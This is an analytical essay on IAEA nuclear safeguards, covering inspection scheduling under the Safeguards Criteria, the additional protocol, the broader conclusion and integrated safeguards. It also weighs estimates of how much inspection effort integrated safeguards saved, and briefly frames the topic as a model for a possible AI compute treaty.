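# Integrated safeguards and the state-level concept as a model for adjusting verification intensity

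## How nuclear inspections were scheduled before 2001

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is affiliated with the United Nations, inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. For decades, how often inspectors visited a site depended largely on the kind and amount of nuclear material there, regardless of the country. Since 2001, the IAEA has made fewer routine visits in countries that gave it wider access and where it found no sign of diverted or hidden material. The change depends on knowing when an inspectorate can safely inspect less often.

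The same question would arise under a compute treaty, a proposed international agreement that would restrict AI development by limiting or monitoring the chips it runs on.

### What a state accepts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA verification. These agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state that signs one must run a national accounting system for its nuclear material, give the IAEA design information on its facilities and submit an opening inventory. It must then report each change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened.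 The system does not cover material still in mines and ore mills, and a state may withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel.

An inspection is mostly auditing. The inspector compares the facility's books with the reports that the state has sent, then checks the books against the material itself by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for a laboratory. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact and the footage shows nobody opening it, the inspector has continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened to the item, and can usually leave the contents alone. Periodically the operator takes a full physical inventory, and the IAEA strikes a balance:

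material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The result is rarely zero, because measurements err, so the inspector has to judge whether error alone explains it. This is a weakness at very large plants. A reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, or 80 kg. The IAEA estimates that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), a history published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that the IAEA and several governments had to write special guidelines for big reprocessing plants because of this problem.

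The model agreement also limits the inspectors. On routine visits they may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, though the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. It can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it must first consult the state. If they disagree, the dispute goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit.

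The model agreement also caps inspection effort, which the IAEA counts in person-days. The IAEA Bulletin, the agency's journal, defined the unit (then a "man-day") as up to eight hours of inspection by one inspector on one calendar day. Each reactor adds at most 50 person-days a year to a state's total. A plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% adds up to 30 × √E or 450 person-days, whichever is larger. E is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are ordinary kilograms. With 900 kg of plutonium, the formula gives 30 × 30 = 900 person-days, and four times as much plutonium only doubles that. A facility with five effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year.

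### How the Safeguards Criteria made a timetable

Those figures are ceilings, and the model agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that still works. How much of the allowance it used depended on its internal rules. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, James Larrimore recalls that Jon Jennekens, who became head of safeguards in 1987, wanted inspectors to work more consistently around the world and ordered a single set of rules for the whole department. Larrimore was technical secretary for the project, and the drafting took three years. The resulting Safeguards Criteria, in use from 1991, listed which checks inspectors should make at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. The IAEA also used the Criteria to grade its own work at each facility.

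The first input to the timetable is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a bomb could be made. It allows for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon. The second is the timeliness goal, the longest time the IAEA aims to let pass before it detects a diversion, which depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into metal weapon parts. The IAEA listed the values in its safeguards glossary of 2001:

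| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
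| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA classifies the materials in the first two rows as unirradiated direct-use material and spent fuel as irradiated direct-use material. The last two rows are indirect-use material, which must be enriched or irradiated in a reactor before it can be used in a bomb.

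The goals follow the conversion times only loosely. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished the weapon's plutonium parts well before the next monthly visit. But the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic, because the IAEA assumed that every state had already built the plants it needed, tested the process with dummy material and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA explains that the Criteria were based on the premise that the ability to convert diverted material "cannot be ruled out, regardless of State-specific factors".

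These numbers are less settled than they look in a table. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, explicitly not as requirements. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the significant quantities are about eight times too high. On that view, the figure for plutonium should be near 1 kg, and inspections designed to detect 8 kg are aimed at the wrong amount.

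The last input is the detection probability, the chance that inspectors would notice if a given amount of material were missing. For accountancy checks, the 2001 glossary gives 90% as the "high" level and 20% as the "low" one. The 2022 edition uses a middle value of 50% in an example about checking fresh fuel for gross defects. The detection probability determines how many items an inspector has to measure. If a store holds 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, the operator could steal a significant quantity by emptying eight of them and leaving convincing dummies. If the inspector picks *n* containers at random, and measuring a dummy always exposes it, the chance of missing all eight is roughly (1 − *n*/100)⁸. The inspector therefore has to measure 25 containers for a 90% chance of catching the theft, about eight for 50%, and three for 20%. The IAEA also sets the probability of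 a false alarm, usually at 5% or less, because someone has to investigate every apparent loss.

### Where the inspectors went

These inputs produced a timetable that did not depend on which country held the material. Inspectors had to check separated plutonium every month, spent fuel ponds every three months and natural uranium stores once a year. The work therefore grew with the size of a country's civil nuclear industry. In the 1990s much of it took place in Japan, Germany and Canada, which had large nuclear industries and gave little cause for suspicion. Iraq, which had declared far less, received relatively few inspections.

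In 1993, IAEA inspections worldwide totalled somewhat more than 8,000 person-days. *The IAEA Safeguards System Moves into the 21st Century* (Goldschmidt, 1999) gives just over 2,200 inspections for 1999, with more than 900 facilities under safeguards and agreements in force with 139 states. Under the three-month rule alone, a country with 50 power reactors, each with spent fuel in its pond, would need 200 visits a year, about one-eleventh of the 1999 world total, not counting inspections of its fuel factories or plutonium stores.

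Larrimore reports that states with big nuclear programmes complained that the IAEA was inspecting them too much. The friction was worst in western Europe, where Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already had its own inspectors and the two agencies had begun to compete. The New Partnership Approach settled the dispute by dividing the work more efficiently.

There was still a decent case for the uniform rule. The IAEA's statute forbids it to discriminate between members, and a rule based only on kilograms and months spares its staff from judging whether a government is honest, which makes it hard to call the result political. The model agreement did leave some room for differences between states by letting the IAEA consider the shape of a state's fuel cycle, its dependence on other countries and the quality of its accounting. The criterion closest to a record of good behaviour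 is whether a state's reports arrive promptly and agree with what the inspectors find.

### Iraq and North Korea

All of this rested on the hypothesis that a violation will produce indications that inspectors should be able to detect, so if they detect none, the IAEA may conclude that the state is complying (Bytchkov and Carlson, *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*). The weakness is that inspectors can detect the indications only if they are near them.

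People at the IAEA knew before 1991 that a state might build a nuclear programme entirely separate from its declared sites. According to NTI, they left the problem alone because they thought that inspectors could not observe such a programme with their existing methods, and that governments would never accept an international police force searching for secret plants. They also expected other countries' intelligence services to detect and report such a programme.

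Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and routine inspections there had not detected anything undeclared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA extensive rights of access, and inspectors found undeclared nuclear material, uranium enrichment work, reprocessing experiments and a weapon design in development. The IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection earlier, but it had no procedures for finding a programme with no obvious links to declared sites, and it did not know where to look.

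More of the same inspections would not have helped, and it is worth being precise about why. A detection probability of 90% is conditional: it is the chance of noticing *if* the missing material came from a site on the list. For a bomb programme that runs entirely outside the list, the figure is close to zero, and an extra visit to a declared reactor leaves it there. A government that means to cheat can also choose its route, and the better the IAEA watches the declared sites, the more attractive the hidden route becomes. (The reverse holds as well. If inspections at declared sites became slack enough, simple theft from the civil stock would be the easier way again.)

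North Korea's case was a little different, because samples taken at its facilities gave inspectors evidence that it had produced plutonium missing from its declaration. The IAEA asked for more information and for access to what looked like stores of nuclear waste, but North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA invoked its right to a special inspection, North Korea refused again, and the Board found it in non-compliance. Careful inspection of declared sites can thus show that a declaration is false, provided that some of the hidden activity passed through them. But inspectors could not determine from those sites how much plutonium was missing, and they could not get into the suspected waste stores.

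Safeguards specialists have since distinguished the correctness of a declaration, meaning that what it lists is accurate, from its completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. The Criteria dealt almost entirely with correctness. The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), which advised the US Congress on technical matters, judged that policing known sites addressed only part of the proliferation problem, and probably not the most important part. Larrimore defends the Criteria as well suited to states that wanted to keep their obligations and were keeping them, but agrees that they were not enough for other states. That seems a fair account of what the Criteria could do, but it is an awkward basis for scheduling inspections, because an inspectorate does not know in advance which kind of state it is dealing with. Iraq, for example, had appeared to be keeping its obligations until 1991.

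### A flat budget

The IAEA had no spare money to look for hidden plants. By the agency's own count, 1993 was the ninth year of zero real growth in its regular budget. GAO's *Nuclear nonproliferation and safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that some members were not paying their contributions, so the agency had difficulty funding even its existing safeguards. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) found that the major contributors were still holding the budget flat. Poorer members insisted on a balance between spending on safeguards and spending on technical aid, which made it harder to raise one without the other.

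Frequent visits to declared sites were the obvious place to look for savings. A 1994 article in the IAEA's bulletin acknowledged that the emphasis on timely detection had turned out to require a lot of inspection effort. In 1993 the agency had begun Programme 93+2, a reform meant to make safeguards more effective and efficient. By early 1996 it was using its existing powers to collect environmental samples, which can carry traces of undeclared work. Wider access required a new legal instrument, the additional protocol, which the Board approved in 1997.

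The two aims supported each other because the timeliness goals rested on a pessimistic assumption. Inspectors returned to spent fuel every three months in case the state had a secret reprocessing plant ready to receive it. Without such a plant, the state would need much longer to make a bomb from stolen spent fuel. If the IAEA could satisfy itself that a country had no hidden plants, it could accept discovering a theft later and use the inspector-days it saved to help search for such plants.

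## What a state must show before inspections are reduced

To qualify for fewer routine inspections, a state must first bring into force an additional protocol, the agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. The IAEA must then reach the broader conclusion, its finding for a given year that all nuclear material in the state, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. The agency may apply integrated safeguards, which include fewer routine inspections, only after reaching that conclusion. The time from the protocol's entry into force to the first broader conclusion has ranged from about two and a half years for Australia to fourteen for Morocco.

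### What the additional protocol adds

The IAEA was already legally responsible for looking for undeclared material. *IAEA Safeguards*, an account by Hibbs, Kuchinov and other American and Russian specialists, points out that the agency's earlier focus on declared sites was a matter of practice, not law. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the IAEA must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct, but inspectors still lacked the means to do so. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a protocol widens the agency's rights to information and access without changing the scope of the safeguards agreement.

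Much of the new information comes from the state itself. Under the model text of 1997, a state must declare any research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium mining to waste storage) that its government funds, authorises or controls, even if the work uses no nuclear material. It must also give the location and capacity of its uranium mines and mills, list factories that make certain specialised goods, such as rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges, and describe every building on its nuclear sites. It reports exports of listed nuclear equipment each quarter and updates its other declarations, including its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once a year. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force.

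A hidden programme needs uranium, equipment and trained people, and analysts can compare any traces of these with the state's declarations. If one state reports exporting centrifuge parts and the buyer's declarations mention no centrifuge work, the IAEA can ask why. Over a longer period, the ten-year plans help analysts judge whether a facility fits the state's stated aims. A laboratory for separating plutonium makes sense in a country that plans to recycle its fuel but looks odd in one that does not. A state that means to cheat will leave its secret site out of its declarations, but it must then keep that omission consistent, year after year, with everything else it declares and with what its trading partners report.

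The protocol also lets inspectors ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, whereas routine inspections took them only to the agreed strategic points. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for an inspection. They can visit declared mines and, to resolve a question or an inconsistency, research laboratories and equipment factories that hold no nuclear material. The IAEA may ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. A state that cannot allow this must try to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

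The Additional Protocol gives inspectors much less than a right to go anywhere at any time. The state may hide commercial secrets, or details that would help someone build a weapon, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol also forbids the IAEA from verifying the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it may not work through the list of sites on a fixed schedule. Inspectors have to choose which sites to visit, whereas under the Safeguards Criteria they follow a timetable.

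To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, which a laboratory then searches for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show that somebody enriched uranium there, and to what level, often years after the work stopped and even after careful cleaning. However, the inspector has to take samples in the right building. The model text also provides for sampling over wide areas, which would ease that problem, but the Board must approve the procedures before the IAEA can use them.

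### How the IAEA draws the broader conclusion

The work starts with a state evaluation group, a team in the safeguards department that follows one country. The group collects the state's accounting reports and protocol declarations, results from inspections and environmental samples, and outside material such as satellite images, scientific papers and information from other governments.

The group then compares all of it. Suppose a university publishes a paper on separating isotopes with lasers, but the state has declared no such research. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that the work concerns a medical isotope or that an official misread the reporting rules. The group asks the state, and if the answer is inadequate, inspectors can ask for access and take samples. Hibbs and colleagues describe this as analysing every anomaly, discrepancy or inconsistency and judging whether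 it points to a safeguards concern.

The group writes up its findings in a State Evaluation Report. Colleagues review the report, and the director of the division responsible for that country approves the findings. A departmental committee then discusses them and recommends a conclusion to the Director General. After considering the recommendation, the Director General reports the IAEA staff's conclusion to the Board in the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report.

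IAEA staff must find no indication that the state diverted declared material before they can consider whether there is any indication of undeclared material or activities. If they find none, they conclude that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities that year. If they can settle only the question of diversion, they conclude that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities.

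Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), sets out the findings that the IAEA published in June 2026 in its Safeguards Statement for 2025. They divide the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements as follows:

| Position of the state | Number | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
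| Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| No protocol in force | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| No protocol in force: Iran | 1 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities at places that the military attacks of June 2025 had not affected; no conclusion for material at some of the affected facilities |
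| No protocol in force, outdated exemption for small holdings | 11 | No conclusion |

The 63 states in the second row have accepted the wider access but receive the same finding as states that have not. A state therefore does not qualify for reduced inspections just by bringing a protocol into force. The 11 states in the last row have little or no nuclear material and use an old arrangement that suspends most of the usual checks. The Board revised the standard text for this arrangement more than twenty years ago, and the EU (2026), in a statement to the Board, urged the remaining states to update or abandon it.

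### How much work is sufficient

The broader conclusion rests on finding no indication of a violation after a sufficient search, which is weaker than proof that no violation exists. In its 2014 document, the IAEA accepts that it can offer credible assurance but never absolute assurance. The credibility of that assurance depends on how likely the year's work was to expose a hidden programme if one existed.

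A little arithmetic shows how much turns on that chance. Call it *d*, and assume that the IAEA can clear up any false alarms in an innocent state. If a year's work produces no sign of a violation, then

odds of a hidden programme afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *d*)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state has a hidden programme (an invented figure), and *d* is the chance that a year of verification would find signs of the programme if it existed. A year without any sign leads to the same finding whatever *d* is, but it reduces the 5% to about 0.5% if *d* is 90%, to 2.6% if *d* is 50%, and only to 4.5% if *d* is 10%.

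The IAEA can calculate *d* for declared material from the number of items that inspectors measure. Nobody can calculate it for a hidden programme, because it depends on how big the programme is, where it is and how well the state has concealed it. This is the main reason people disagree about how much work is sufficient.

The IAEA expresses its performance at declared facilities as the probability of detecting a diversion within a given time. Hibbs and colleagues found no comparable measure explained in the agency's documents for its search for undeclared activities. They conclude that other governments now find it harder to be sure that the agency has done enough work to support a conclusion. They want the IAEA to publish an account of how it draws conclusions, corroborates information from third parties, and measures and controls the quality of its work. They see little risk in this, since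 they do not consider the internal procedures particularly sensitive.

The IAEA has good reason to keep its evaluation of a particular country secret, since a government that knew exactly which signs would raise suspicion could plan around them. The four specialists ask only for the general method. Another reason to publish the method is that the staff who draw the conclusion work for an agency that saves inspection effort when they do, although with 63 states still waiting, they do not seem to draw it freely. Even full disclosure would leave *d* unknown, but it would let outsiders judge whether the analysts had looked in sensible places.

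The IAEA used to be more open about its uncertainty. In some of its early yearly statements, it cautioned that its assurance depended on the type of agreement, the state's cooperation, and the staff and equipment available. In the statement for 1991, written after the discoveries in Iraq, the agency warned that a state could break its agreement without detection, particularly at undeclared facilities. In a 2002 document for the Board, the IAEA again acknowledged that all safeguards conclusions are uncertain, and Hibbs and colleagues suggest repeating this in the yearly reports. Doing so would have no downside and would help, because a bare statement that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities sounds certain.

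The conclusion also covers only one year, and the IAEA has to draw it again for the next. Japan first received it for 2003 and has received it every year since, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. A long run like that is reassuring, but the yearly searches overlap, so each new one adds less assurance than an independent search would. A warehouse that gave analysts no reason for suspicion this year will probably give them none next year. Only if the searches were independent, and *d* were 50%, would five years cut the odds of a hidden programme by a factor of 32. Old conclusions also lose some of their value because a state can start a hidden programme later. The IAEA can withhold the conclusion from a state that previously had it, as it has done with Ukraine.

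### The wait for a first conclusion

The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion in its report for 1999, for Australia and one other state. The waits in the table are measured from the protocol's entry into force to the publication of the first conclusion.

| State | Protocol in force | First year covered | Conclusion published | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | December 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2½ years |
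| Japan | December 1999 | 2003 | 2004 | 4½ years |
| Canada | September 2000 | 2004 | 2005 | nearly 5 years |
| South Korea | February 2004 | 2007 | 2008 | just over 4 years |
| Morocco | April 2011 | 2024 | 2025 | 14 years |

Japan and Canada both had large nuclear industries and decades of records for the IAEA to reconcile. Canada had been mining uranium and running reactors since the 1940s. A wait of four or five years seems unsurprising for states like these, but it meant that inspections could not be reduced quickly in the countries that required much of the routine inspection effort.

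Morocco has only one small research reactor, so the size of its nuclear industry cannot explain why the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for it in its findings for 2024. Because the agency does not publish its evaluations of individual countries, outsiders cannot tell whether such a delay comes from a hard question, slow answers from the government, or low priority for analysts' time. This uncertainty affects a government's incentive to open its laboratories, because it cannot know when, or even whether, it will get fewer inspections in return.

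### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea disclosed serious omissions within months of its protocol's entry into force. In August 2004 it told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. The government said it had discovered this while preparing its first declaration under the protocol. The scientists had produced about 0.2 grams, enriched to roughly 10% on average and 77% at most. It also emerged that researchers had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s, and that the institute had made about 150 kg of uranium metal in undeclared facilities and later used some of the metal in the laser experiments.

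The IAEA already had suspicions, so the disclosure was not wholly spontaneous. Environmental samples from the late 1990s had shown traces of plutonium at the old research reactor in Seoul. The agency had also asked to visit the laser laboratories before the protocol was in force, and South Korea had refused. Inspectors had found clues under the older system but had struggled to follow them up until the state took on new obligations.

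Inspectors went to South Korea several times that autumn to take samples, examine records and question the scientists. In November 2004 the Director General reported to the Board that the plutonium came to about 0.7 grams, less than one ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. He found no indication that the experiments had continued, but called the failure to report them a matter of serious concern. The Board shared the concern and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. It made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

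Pierre Goldschmidt, head of IAEA safeguards when the case emerged, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in non-compliance and that the Board's leniency set a bad precedent. If a friendly state can secretly enrich uranium without a formal finding against it, other states will ask why the rules are stricter for them. In the Board's defence, the quantities were tiny, and punishing a state for what it reveals in its first declaration would encourage others to reveal less.

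The IAEA did not draw the broader conclusion for South Korea until June 2008, in its report for 2007. It first had to satisfy itself that the corrected account was complete and that no such work was still going on. A state with past violations can therefore qualify if it explains them well enough. Judging by the dates, the disclosure did not delay the conclusion much, since South Korea waited slightly less than Japan or Canada. One case cannot establish a rule, but the comparison gives other governments some reason to disclose past violations early.

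### How many states have qualified

In the 2025 figures, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, and 75 of them (54%) had the broader conclusion. For 2018, Hibbs and colleagues give 70 out of 129, also 54%. As more protocols entered into force, the number of states without the conclusion rose slightly, from 59 to 63. Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026, according to the EU, and now also await an evaluation.

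Some counts of protocols are higher. The IAEA listed 144 states with one in force at the end of June 2025, of which 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six, India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, cannot receive the broader conclusion because they have not put all their nuclear material under safeguards.

After the IAEA draws the conclusion, it must settle practical arrangements with the state before integrated safeguards can begin. This seldom causes a long delay. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, counted 71 of the 75 states with the conclusion as being under integrated safeguards in 2024, and 70 of 74 in 2023. The IAEA counted 53 states under integrated safeguards in 2014.

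## How much inspection effort was saved

Total inspection effort rose unevenly between 1980 and 2022, although by 2022 the IAEA had put 69 states under integrated safeguards. The IAEA counted 13,248 calendar days in the field in 2015, and its *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* gives over 14,600 for 2021. One reason is that the amount of safeguarded material grew, by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018 according to an IAEA leaflet. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) also notes that the effort required of the agency "continues to increase". Any saving is therefore the difference between the work inspectors did and the work the old timetable would have required, which nobody can observe directly.

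The IAEA could have estimated that gap from its own files, but NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) found no evidence that anyone had systematically documented, analysed or reported such savings.

### A regression on 43 years of data

Zoe Gastelum, who works on safeguards at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, carried out the first statistical test. In *Quantifying Safeguards Innovations* (2024), she took yearly totals for 1980 to 2022 from the IAEA's published reports. She then used linear regression to find the weights with which a set of factors best reproduced each year's person-days of inspection.

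She expected four factors to raise the total: the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the number of additional protocols in force. She expected three others to lower it: the number of states under integrated safeguards, the number of data streams that cameras and sensors send straight to the IAEA's offices, and voluntary government funding for purposes such as equipment and training. She added the calendar year to account for any steady trend. As a check, she ran the same model on the number of inspections.

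The table gives the results of the two full models. "Significant" means that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time.

| Factor | Effect on person-days | Effect on number of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One more state under integrated safeguards | 176 fewer | Not significant |
| One more additional protocol | Increase of similar size | Decrease |
| One more remote data stream | About 2.5 more | Not significant |
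| More voluntary funding | Not significant | Not significant |

When Gastelum dropped the number of facilities from the model, the estimated effect of integrated safeguards changed only slightly, to 178 fewer person-days. The estimated reduction was still large in a third version that included only integrated safeguards, protocols and the calendar year.

The result for remote data is odd because the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days in 2010. Gastelum suggests that inspectors may have filled the freed time with other work. But at 2.5 extra days per stream, the 1,790 streams in 2022 would have added nearly 4,500 days, which is hard to believe of equipment meant to replace visits. Perhaps the IAEA put more cameras where it already had more work.

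Gastelum found an effect on the number of inspections only after leaving out all four workload factors. That smaller model gives about 9.5 fewer inspections per state, but it explains little of the variation, and she warns against using it for prediction. It also fits badly with the main result, because saving 176 person-days by avoiding 9.5 inspections would mean that each avoided inspection took more than 18 person-days. In 2015, inspectors spent only about six calendar days in the field per inspection.

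### Whether 176 days per state is plausible

Multiplying Gastelum's figure by 69 states gives an implied saving of about 12,100 person-days a year, or about one and a half times the IAEA's entire inspection effort in 1993. The IAEA's 2023 total was only a little larger than this supposed saving, at over 14,000 days according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's recent totals are in calendar days in the field, a looser unit that in 2021 included 2,136 days of pandemic quarantine. On these numbers, integrated safeguards would have nearly halved the inspection effort otherwise needed.

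An average saving per state means little when states differ so much in size. The 53 states that the IAEA listed under integrated safeguards in 2014 included Monaco, Palau and the Holy See, which never had 176 person-days of inspection to save. *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year* (Tirone, 2020) reported 1,103 person-days in 2019 for Iran alone, which is not under integrated safeguards. Most of the saving must have come from a few countries with large nuclear industries. But Gastelum had no data on individual states, and a regression on world totals counts Japan and Palau equally, as one state each.

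A more serious problem is that the main variables rose together. No additional protocol existed before 1997, remote data transfer began in 1998, and the first states came under integrated safeguards in 2001. All three counts are therefore zero for the first 17 years and then rise. A regression can estimate their combined effect, but it is hard to separate their individual effects. Suppose two protocols enter into force for every state that comes under integrated safeguards. A model that adds 100 days per protocol and subtracts 200 per state under integrated safeguards then predicts the same totals as a model in which neither has any effect.

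The result for protocols suggests that something like this happened. With about 140 protocols in force, an extra 176 person-days for each would come to some 24,600 a year, far more than IAEA inspectors worked in total. Governments' accounts also point to a much smaller effect. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) surveyed 20 states for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Of the 17 that gave a figure, 13 received one to four requests a year for access under their protocols and three received fewer than one, which is too few visits to take 176 person-days.

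Gastelum expects the extra work from a protocol to end once the state comes under integrated safeguards. Her model cannot show this because it counts every protocol in force, old or new. Taken literally, the model implies that a state that completes both steps needs about as much inspection as before. The direction of her main result is believable and held in all three models of person-days, but her estimate of its size is probably much too large.

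### Other estimates

Gastelum also quotes a much lower estimate from Xerri and Nackaerts (2004), who put the saving at about 5% of all inspection person-days, and about 20% at reactors and factories that make low-enriched fuel. If the whole saving came from those sites, they accounted for about a quarter of inspection days, so ending inspections there altogether would have saved no more than that.

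A 5 per cent saving on 14,000 days is 700 days. NTI gives a similar figure, several hundred days, for the saving from checking spent fuel yearly instead of quarterly at light-water reactors, the most common type. Xerri and Nackaerts's 2004 estimate may be too low for today, because neither Canada nor South Korea had received the broader conclusion at the time.

Rockwood's survey comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Of the 15 surveyed states under integrated safeguards, 13 reported fewer routine visits, with reductions from just under 10% to almost 70%. One reported more visits, and one could not separate the effect of integrated safeguards from other causes. Euratom's data show that inspections in EU states without nuclear weapons fell by an average of 37–40% between 2004 and 2017, except in three states with little or no nuclear activity.

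These falls are much larger than 5%, but they are measured in visits. A routine visit to a reactor takes less time than a full stocktaking at a plant that handles plutonium, so a 40% drop in visits can be a much smaller drop in inspection days. Some of the decline had other causes. One state attributed its fall partly to having less nuclear activity and less weapon-usable material. In three others, visits later rose again for reasons such as new facilities or damaged fuel.

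In 2014 the IAEA offered a different kind of evidence that integrated safeguards had made it more efficient:

| Group of states in 2014 | Number | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| Protocol in force, no broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | 55 | About 2% | More than 20% |

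Inspections cost much less per unit of material in the first group, but large nuclear industries would be cheaper to inspect per unit under any rules. Every state needs its own evaluation, however little material it holds, and inspection effort grows more slowly than the amount of material. Under the square-root formula in the model agreement, a plant with 36 times as much plutonium has a ceiling on inspection effort only six times as high. The first group held about 37 times as much material as the second and took about six times as much of the budget. The match with the formula is partly coincidence, since the formula applies to single plants, not groups of states. Still, economies of scale alone could produce a difference in unit cost this large.

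The third group's share was high partly because the group included Iran. Isolating the effect of integrated safeguards would require comparing the cost of safeguards in the same states before and after integrated safeguards were introduced, allowing for changes in their nuclear industries.

### Costs outside the count

Person-days leave out travel and everything IAEA staff do at headquarters. Integrated safeguards rely heavily on that desk work because analysts have to evaluate each state as a whole.

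Cameras and sensors that replace visits also cost money. At the end of 2013 the IAEA had 278 remotely monitored camera and radiation systems at 123 facilities. It acknowledged that it has to buy, install and maintain such systems, and that they can increase the work at headquarters. A fall of 100 person-days of inspection therefore does not mean that the agency has freed 100 days of staff time.

The IAEA also has extra work before a state qualifies, because it carries out the old routine inspections alongside the wider search. In Rockwood's survey, the wait for the broader conclusion averaged 4.5 years for states with large nuclear industries and 2.2 years for states that had a research reactor but no power reactors. Integrated safeguards usually began one to three years after the conclusion. In a state with a large nuclear industry, the IAEA could therefore do extra work for five to seven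 years before it saved any effort.

The net saving depends on the amount of extra work needed initially, which nobody has published. If that work were as large each year as the later annual saving, the IAEA would need another five to seven years to recover the effort. The large states in Rockwood's survey had been under integrated safeguards for an average of 11 years by the end of 2017, so on that assumption the IAEA had probably recovered the effort for most of them.

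### The burden on governments

Governments had to report more in exchange for fewer inspections. Sixteen of the 20 states in Rockwood's survey had to change their laws or regulations because of the protocol. Fourteen of the safeguards authorities reported no increase in their budgets, and 11 hired no extra staff. Six took on between one and four staff or consultants each. Euratom spent about €3 million on preparations before its protocol came into force.

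Part of the burden fell on people who had never dealt with inspectors. Ten states said that other bodies, such as universities, companies and export licensing offices, needed more resources. Several authorities had trouble finding out who was doing research they now had to declare, and five learned of work they had not known about or had not been tracking.

The burden was heaviest at the start. One state received about 50 questions from the IAEA in the first year, but most states later received no more than a few a year. Answering them usually took between a few hours and a month of staff time annually. All but two of the states saw benefits, including better control of their own nuclear material and exports. These answers are encouraging, but all 20 states had already accepted a protocol and volunteered for the survey, so it did not include governments that had stayed out because of the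 burden.

### Whether detection suffered

Detection of missing spent fuel at reactors became slower by design, because under integrated safeguards the IAEA checks the fuel once a year instead of every three months. If an inspector is certain to notice a missing fuel assembly at the next visit, the average delay before detection is six weeks with quarterly visits and six months with yearly visits. Unannounced or random inspections can shorten this delay and make theft harder to plan.

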